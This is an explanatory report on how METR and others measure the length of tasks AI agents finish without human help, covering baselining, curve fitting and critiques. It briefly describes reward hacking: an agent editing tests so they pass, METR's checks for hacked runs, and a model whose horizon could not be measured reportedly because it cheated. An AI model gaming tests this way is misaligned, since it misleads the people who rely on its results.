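# The length of tasks that AI agents finish without human help

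## What task length, success and "without human help" mean

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). Developers and outside evaluators now often describe how capable agents are by the length of the tasks they can finish. They state that length in human time, so a four-hour task is one that would take a skilled person four hours. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated that the best models could finish tasks about a working week long. In the same month OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, a figure that Udinmwen (2026) discusses in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These results are far apart, but both can be right because METR and OpenAI mean different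 things by finishing a task and by doing it alone.

METR tracks task length mainly because agents that can work alone for long periods could end up doing the bulk of AI research. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in *AXRP's David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, that this is what METR worries about most. Progress could then outrun the tests meant to catch dangerous systems. Rein's rough threshold was a 40-hour work week. He thought it at least plausible that a developer could delegate weeks of work to agents that handle tasks of that length, though he had grown less sure after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed software developers by about 20%. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still presents its evidence as relevant to the speed of AI research. Anthropic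 and Google DeepMind also base some of their risk thresholds on whether a model can complete certain multi-step tasks alone, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to know how far agents already drive research inside the labs.

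### How an agent works through a task

A language model only produces text. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. It gives the model the instructions and the current state of the computer. The model reasons about what to do and writes an action, such as a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, and the process repeats. Some scaffolds have the model propose several actions at each step, review them and pick one.

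The loop stops when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. In 2025 METR's limit was around 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is about as much text as six Bibles. On the longer tasks, agents used those tokens on only 10 to 50 actions, with a lot of reasoning before each.

### Task length, run time and steps

In an invented example, a small company's billing program occasionally charges a customer twice, and the task is to find the cause and fix it without breaking anything else. Four programmers who have never seen the code try it. Three succeed, in two, four and eight hours, and the fourth gives up after six. An agent then completes the task in 25 minutes and 30 steps. It reads the payment code, reproduces the fault, tries a fix, finds that it breaks refunds, and tries another.

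The task length is four hours by the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people, called baseliners, to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (here, the cube root of the three times multiplied together). One slow person affects this mean less than a plain average, which would be four hours and forty minutes. The calculation leaves out the fourth programmer, who did not succeed. Rein defended this by arguing that people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as boredom or a tool they have never used. But Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that treating a failed attempt as proof that the task takes longer than the time spent would raise the measured lengths.

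A task's length also depends on whose time is counted. A programmer who maintains the billing program every day might need one hour, so METR advises people to read its two-hour tasks as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Many long tasks have no measured time, and Cotra (2026) warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that their lengths are more often guesses.

The run time is 25 minutes, but it might be 50 on a slower server, even though the task would be no harder. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

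People often confuse task length with run time when they read about time horizons. A time horizon is the task length at which evaluators expect a model to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to results on many tasks. A five-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two quantities for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours half the time. In actual use, 99.9% of Claude Code's turns lasted no more than about 42 minutes, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Part of the gap arises because task length is measured in human time and turn length in machine time.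 The rest comes from the setting, since METR's test agents work with nobody around, while in actual use people interrupt and agents stop to ask questions.

The combined run time of many agents also doesn't show how long their individual tasks are. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, but that figure adds together the run time of many agents, often several per researcher at once.

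The remaining measure is the number of steps, 30 in this example. Rein suspects that the number of actions a task requires is close to what evaluators really want to measure. This fits the observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. But steps are hard to count consistently, because one agent step can be a one-word command or a whole program, and the programmer who took eight hours did not work in steps at all. METR has tried counting them without learning much, and Rein had become more pessimistic about the idea.

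Human time is easy to understand and can put very different tasks on one scale. METR's tasks range from guessing which of a few files holds a password (seconds), through writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file (a few minutes for an experienced data scientist), to repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled the part that represents its input (about eight hours). By design, the scale does not measure expertise. By 2025 models could answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, but they still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

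### Why 1,000 one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task

A time horizon measures what Kwa calls "serial human labor". If the billing company had 1,000 unrelated one-hour faults, 1,000 programmers could clear them in an hour, so METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It treats a search through ten million words for a few particular facts the same way, because anyone can cut the text into pieces and hand them out. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially split it. In the double-charging case, for example, the second fix made sense only to someone who had seen the first one break refunds.

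The distinction between one long task and many short ones matters because mistakes carry forward in connected work. An agent that gets 99% of separate problems right will solve about 990 out of 1,000. If the same 1,000 problems were steps in a single task, and the agent had to get every step right the first time, it would finish the task about once in 23,000 tries. Agents do better than that on real tasks because they notice and fix some of their own errors. Still, a project that kept agents busy for days may have consisted of many short tasks, so its run time alone doesn't show whether they completed a long one.

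### Success needs a rate and a judge

An agent that fixes the billing fault today may fail at it tomorrow, so METR gives each agent six runs at every task. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% success rate may be enough when failures do little damage and are obvious, but Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more because errors are damaging and hard to spot.

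Someone or something also has to decide what counts as success. Suppose the agent stops the double charges by refusing any second payment from the same customer within a day. If the company's tests only look for duplicates, the fix passes even though it turns away honest customers who buy twice. Automatic scoring, in which a program such as a set of software tests judges the work, would record a success, but expert review, in which a qualified person decides whether they would accept and use the work, would record a failure. An agent might even edit the tests so that they pass, which is a form of reward hacking, or getting a passing score without doing what the task intended. METR uses automatic scoring and has people check suspicious runs for reward hacks, but it acknowledges that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole. OpenAI relies on another AI system to classify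 the outcomes of tasks its researchers give to agents.

### The degrees of human help

A person can help an agent before, during or after its run.

| When | Kind of help | In the billing example | Does "fully autonomous" rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Writing the specification | Describing the fault and what must keep working | No |
| Before | Supplying tests | Providing a program that checks charges and refunds | No |
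| During | Approving actions | Clicking "yes" before a command runs | Yes |
| During | Correcting mid-task | Pointing out that the first fix breaks refunds | Yes |
| After | Choosing among attempts | Comparing four fixes and keeping one | Often unclear |
| After | Repairing the result | Rewriting the part that blocks honest customers | Often unclear |

The "yes" rows follow Feng and colleagues, who sort agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. A collaborator shares the work, a consultant gives feedback and preferences, and an approver steps in only for blockers such as a missing password or for consequential actions. An observer can only watch the agent and switch it off. Only this last level is fully autonomous. The scheme is still current; the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats it. But even an observer's agent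 starts from a user's request, so "fully autonomous" covers only what happens between the request and the result.

People can give an agent a lot of help before the run starts. Rein mentioned a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, partly because they specify what the agent should do, and working that out is much of the difficulty of real work. The billing company might have started with only a customer's complaint that a bank statement looked odd, which somebody then had to turn into a task. METR's staff also choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it on a separate set of practice tasks before the test begins.

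Approvals are usually the weakest form of help during a run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, and Anthropic suspects that many click without reading. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so reviewing a plan provides far more guidance than answering a permission request. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these permission clicks with an automated check by default. The many human decisions this removes from a typical session probably involved very little thought.

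An intervention is a correction, hint or decision that a person gives an agent after the task has started. People sometimes intervene when the agent isn't failing. Anthropic classified why users interrupt Claude Code, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

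Help after the run, such as picking the best attempt or repairing the result, is the easiest to overlook. If an agent has an even chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time, so a person who can recognise a good attempt will see a 94% success rate. METR's GPT-5 results suggest a smaller gain in practice, because extra attempts don't help with the third of tasks on which the agent always fails. Repairs can also use up the time the agent saved. Kwa argues that estimating a gain in research speed from time horizons requires counting the hours people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. Halving the number of interventions would cut that labour by less than half, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

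The unassisted success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with no intervention. If an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks correctly, 40 of them with no intervention, its success rate is 70% and its unassisted success rate is 40%. Published figures sometimes use a different denominator, such as successful tasks only. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Readers can't calculate the unassisted success rate from that figure without knowing how many tasks failed.

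We also can't tell from the 40% what the agent could have done alone. It might have achieved some of the other 30 successes without help, only later or less tidily. Feng and colleagues propose a way to find out. The agent first runs with no help, then gets a little more human involvement in each round until it passes, and the testers record the least that was enough.

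## METR's time horizon: how it is estimated and what it showed to mid-2026

METR's time horizon is the closest thing there is to a direct measurement of the length of software tasks an agent can finish alone, because METR gives its agents no help once a run has started. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In early 2025 the best model had a 50% time horizon of just under an hour. By May 2026 the highest estimate was "at least 16 hours", and METR had few tasks long enough to measure anything higher.

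### Collecting tasks and timing people

The tasks come from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 157 of the 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. These cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and they take people from about a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30, by writing code for a graphics processor.

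Five more tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research. In one, the agent may run only small training experiments and must predict the best settings for a much larger one. The remaining 66 tasks are "software atomic actions" that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which team should investigate an alert. METR wrote them to measure models as weak as GPT-2, which could not complete longer tasks.

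An HCAST task consists of instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. An agent can do all the work by typing commands. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train their models on them, even by accident.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed people for its original study. These people, called baseliners, worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, which came from HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded.

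METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as in the billing example. Kwa and colleagues chose it because it predicts agents' results better than the plain average. A geometric mean suits baseliners' times for a task because they tend to differ by multiples, with one person taking twice as long as another and a third taking half as long.

METR instead gives every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours, because baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task. If no baseliner has completed a task, METR's staff estimate its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. They did this for 21 tasks in the original study. People disagree about whether such estimates are too high or too low.

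### Running and scoring the agents

METR runs each agent six times on each task (about eight in the original study), for a total of roughly 1,000 runs per agent. These should take about a day, but METR usually needs one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing and people have to check the results.

METR scores every run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with partial scores, it sets a pass mark. On HCAST tasks, this mark is the target that the human baseliners were trying to reach, so agents and people had to meet the same standard to succeed.

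METR then looks for reward hacking. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. They also check whether the agent failed only because it ran out of tokens. These checks matter most for the strongest models, because the suite has few long tasks and a handful of false passes on them could raise a model's time horizon a lot.

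### Fitting the curve

In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) models an agent's chance of passing a task with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length and h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and exp is the exponential function. The term log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times you have to double the task length to reach the horizon, so it is 3 when the horizon is eight times as long as the task. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

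METR knows t and whether each run passed or failed. It picks the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable. It fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' horizons.

Tasks in the suite also come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can solve one crossword can probably solve another, so counting each one in full would give crosswords too much influence. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

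METR gets its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the curve to the resulting sample. It repeats this thousands of times, and the 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. These intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the estimate depends a lot on which tasks are in the suite. But a draw with unusually hard tasks lowers the estimates for all models together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend over time than in the horizon of any single model.

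### From a 50% horizon to higher success rates

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the 80% figure as that of the most advanced model at the time.

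The slope follows from these two numbers. In minutes they are 719 and 70, a ratio of 10.3, which is 3.36 doublings. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the formula requires β times the number of doublings to equal the natural logarithm of the odds. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so β is 1.39 divided by 3.36, or about 0.41. (METR also writes the formula with natural logarithms throughout, which makes the same slope about 0.60.)

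The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 90% the odds of success are nine to one, and dividing the natural logarithm of 9 (2.20) by β gives 5.3 doublings. The 90% horizon is therefore about one-fortieth of the 50% horizon, or 18 minutes. The 95% horizon is about 5 minutes, and the 99% horizon about 19 seconds. The curve is just as shallow above the 50% horizon, so Opus 4.6 still has a predicted 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, which is twice that horizon.

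The figures above 80% are extrapolations, and METR doesn't report them. According to Kwa's note for METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in its whole suite. That number is statistically reasonable, since a model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR adds that many of the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

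Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. Kwa described it as something of an afterthought, added to check whether the trend held at another success rate. It is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has a single slope for the whole range of tasks. A model that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, so its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on any task.

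### What a 50% horizon means for a single task

A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks on average, though its chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. If it had an even chance at every such task, six runs at the same task would all pass or all fail only about 3% of the time.

In practice agents are far more consistent. GPT-5 got the same result in every run on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. So the 50% is mostly an average over tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't, along with some where its result varies from run to run. Someone who repeatedly delegates the same kind of task might see a success rate close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the task.

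Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Even that share is high, because most models nearly always pass very short tasks and nearly always fail very long ones. Something other than task length must therefore decide much of the outcome, and length, measured as the time a person needs, captures it only loosely.

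Because of the same consistency, requiring repeated success shortens the horizon less than one might expect. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing all four of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 behaves like the average model, it would have an even chance of passing all four runs on tasks a little over five hours long.

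### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

None of this explains why longer tasks are harder. An agent that can do eight hours of work could in principle do a sixteen-hour task as two eight-hour tasks in a row. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, just as a radioactive substance decays over time, and its 50% horizon is a half-life.

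In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a long task consisted of many small steps, an error in any step could make the whole attempt fail, and the agent rarely recovered from its mistakes.

The half-life model has only one number to fit, so it predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. Three stretches of work with an 80% chance each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5, or 0.32. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% one, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Applying both curves to Opus 4.6 gives very different answers:

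| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 h 59 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 95% | 5 min | 53 min |
| 99% | 19 s | 10 min |

Ord's model seemed to fit the data of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of METR's study, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them, 0.25, was close to the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts, given how noisy the estimates were. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 0.10. A few failures on very easy tasks account for part of the gap, because they flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, but the ratio was still well below 0.32.

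Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible version of Ord's idea on METR's data. It uses the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant, as in Ord's version, when κ is 1, rises when κ is higher, and falls when κ is lower. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a κ of about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this means that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute, and that this decline is steeper for people.

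This persuaded Ord, who replaced the constant hazard rate with a falling one in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But Hamilton's Weibull curve fits METR's data only about as well as METR's own curve, with a better fit for seven models and a worse fit for seven others. The two curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the useful data lie, but diverge at high success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Nobody can tell from the present data which curve is right, so any claim about how long an agent can work at 99% reliability is close to a guess.

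Zhao doubts that these curves show anything about how failures build up within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent would pass 73% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks, because it would still complete half of the easy ones. An agent that also passed 73% of one-hour tasks, but failed at the same constant rate on every task, would pass under 1% of 16-hour tasks. The first agent's failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can never rule it out. In principle, the failure rate could even rise during each task.

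Repeated runs can help test whether failure rates fall during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing an equally difficult two-hour task once. The task length at which agents pass twice in a row should then be exactly half the length at which they pass once. If failure rates fall during a task, it should be half or less. In METR's data, it tends to be more than half. Zhao's test rejects a falling failure rate for all five leading models in the original data, but on the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

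I think this counts against the reassuring reading of Hamilton's results, on which agents settle into a task and become safer as they go.

It doesn't prove that failure becomes more likely with time, though. The same pattern would appear if human time were a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent, as the unanimous runs suggest. Zhao's test also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data.

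Settling the matter requires experiments that vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports one such experiment, with 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as it would with a constant chance of failure at each step. In the others, strong models had nearly perfect success rates up to a certain length, after which the rates dropped sharply. How quickly success fell depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. So Ord's original mechanism may well hold within many tasks, even though a mixed suite like METR's doesn't show one clean half-life.

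### The original study and its seven-month doubling

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. The suite then had 170 tasks, and the study covered leading models going back to 2019. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, and just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes.

The horizons lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means they grew roughly exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. By extending the line, they arrived at a central estimate of mid-2029 for when a model would reach a 50% horizon of one month of work (167 hours). They also noted that growth since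 2024 might be faster, in which case a month-long horizon could arrive in 2027.

Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what had changed. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a model from 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, although the tasks it failed were also harder. Much of the growth in time horizons thus seems to come from agents detecting errors and trying something else.

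### Time Horizon 1.1 and the models of 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or a task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results.

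METR re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
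| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The added long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 considerably, but it still ran from under three hours to over twelve. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from about two and a quarter hours to more than three and a half, although the model had not changed.

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

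Some of this comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it hadn't set strict rules for selecting them. But the old suite also showed faster growth since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates a 40% acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024. Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April of that year. The acceleration looks real, though its size and date are uncertain.

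In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that models solved so much of it that it could barely measure their limits. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat and raised the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January figures in the table do not.

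In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours, so the interval extends well beyond the longest task METR had tested. METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

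The page never listed all the strongest models, either. As of that update, METR had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it says it doesn't have the capacity to test every release. In June it failed to get a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert links that failure to cheating by the model. METR's November 2026 estimate of about a working week draws on longer tests.

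## Why METR's estimates may be too high or too low

METR's estimates for the models of 2026 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried in its calculation lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. The growth rate is more reliable than the individual estimates. If every task in the suite takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same.

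### Tasks cleaner than real work

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks systematically differ from real work. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended they can be. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. They rarely have to ration a resource, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. Real work is often harder in these respects, so METR's horizons probably overstate the length of real tasks that agents can finish.

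The study also scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, and no model at the time passed more than 30% of the messier half. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are much less messy than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. But the 30% is a success rate across tasks of many lengths, so we can't tell from it how much to shorten the horizon.

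Real tasks also depend on things that only the people involved know. Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (2025) why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. An email may take ten minutes to write, but an agent doesn't know what the sender discussed with the recipient last week or whether the sender wants the job on offer. Epoch also pointed out that horizons depend heavily on the field. If METR had tested chess, even programs from the early 1990s might have had horizons of hours or days. Kwa's note for METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies only to self-contained software and research tasks.

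### Baseliners who lack context or work slowly

People who know a codebase can work much faster than METR's baseliners. On some issues from METR's own code, the staff who maintain it were 5 to 18 times faster. At that ratio, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. This is probably an extreme case, because METR designs its tasks to need little background. Still, METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time looking up or recalling things such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

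METR accepts that the people it timed probably took longer than experts would in their daily jobs, because they had less context. It argues that the comparison is still fair, since the agents also start without context. That is a good defence of the test, but a company still can't use the time horizon to judge how an agent compares with the employee who wrote the code.

Witkin also objects that paying baseliners by the hour rewarded them for working slowly. On HCAST, METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time spent on the task, and the fastest got an additional bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. If the average is four hours, a baseliner who earns $80 an hour gets $80 for taking an extra hour and $320 for being the fastest. A one-in-three chance of being the fastest is worth about $107,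 so the two incentives roughly cancel. A baseliner who could move straight on to another paid task would lose nothing by finishing early. Epoch AI thinks the pay instead encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks with better expected earnings.

If people give up on hard tasks, METR's task lengths come out too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of one task that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to a hundred. METR would assign both tasks about the same length, because it stopped most attempts after about eight hours and averages only the successful ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

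METR's choice of baseliners could matter even more. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the baseliners were systematically slower or faster than the right comparison group by as much as individual baseliners typically differ from one another.

### Guessed times for the longest tasks

METR had to guess the lengths of most of its longest tasks, and its analysis found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The HCAST contributor particularly doubts the estimate for their own task, because METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly but dislikes the incentive.

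Even unbiased guesses of how long tasks take can make the best models look too capable, because when guesses are rough, many of the longest are likely to be overestimates. Suppose ten tasks each take a person ten hours, but METR's guesses range from four hours to 25. An agent that can do ten-hour tasks will pass the one labelled 25 hours, and METR will credit it with a 25-hour task.

METR tried to measure this effect by adding extra random errors to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to task lengths with no errors. That lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so greatly exaggerated guesses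 of task length can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

The same errors probably make METR's 80% horizons very roughly 20% too low. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from 2026, argued that those horizons are about ten times too high. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and at an 80% success rate the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For one leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42.

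METR researchers replied that their curve already allows for this variation, because they fit it to easy and hard tasks together. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The reanalysis treated METR's guessed times as exact, so a task with a badly guessed time looked unusually easy or hard. That probably explains much of the disagreement and makes the tenfold claim hard to accept.

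### A handful of long tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons rose from one hour to four that year, while METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons. If so, the estimate was too low for other kinds of software work. One of METR's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was one of his main concerns.

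By 2026, a single task could substantially change METR's estimate. METR's Joel Becker said in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20 hours.

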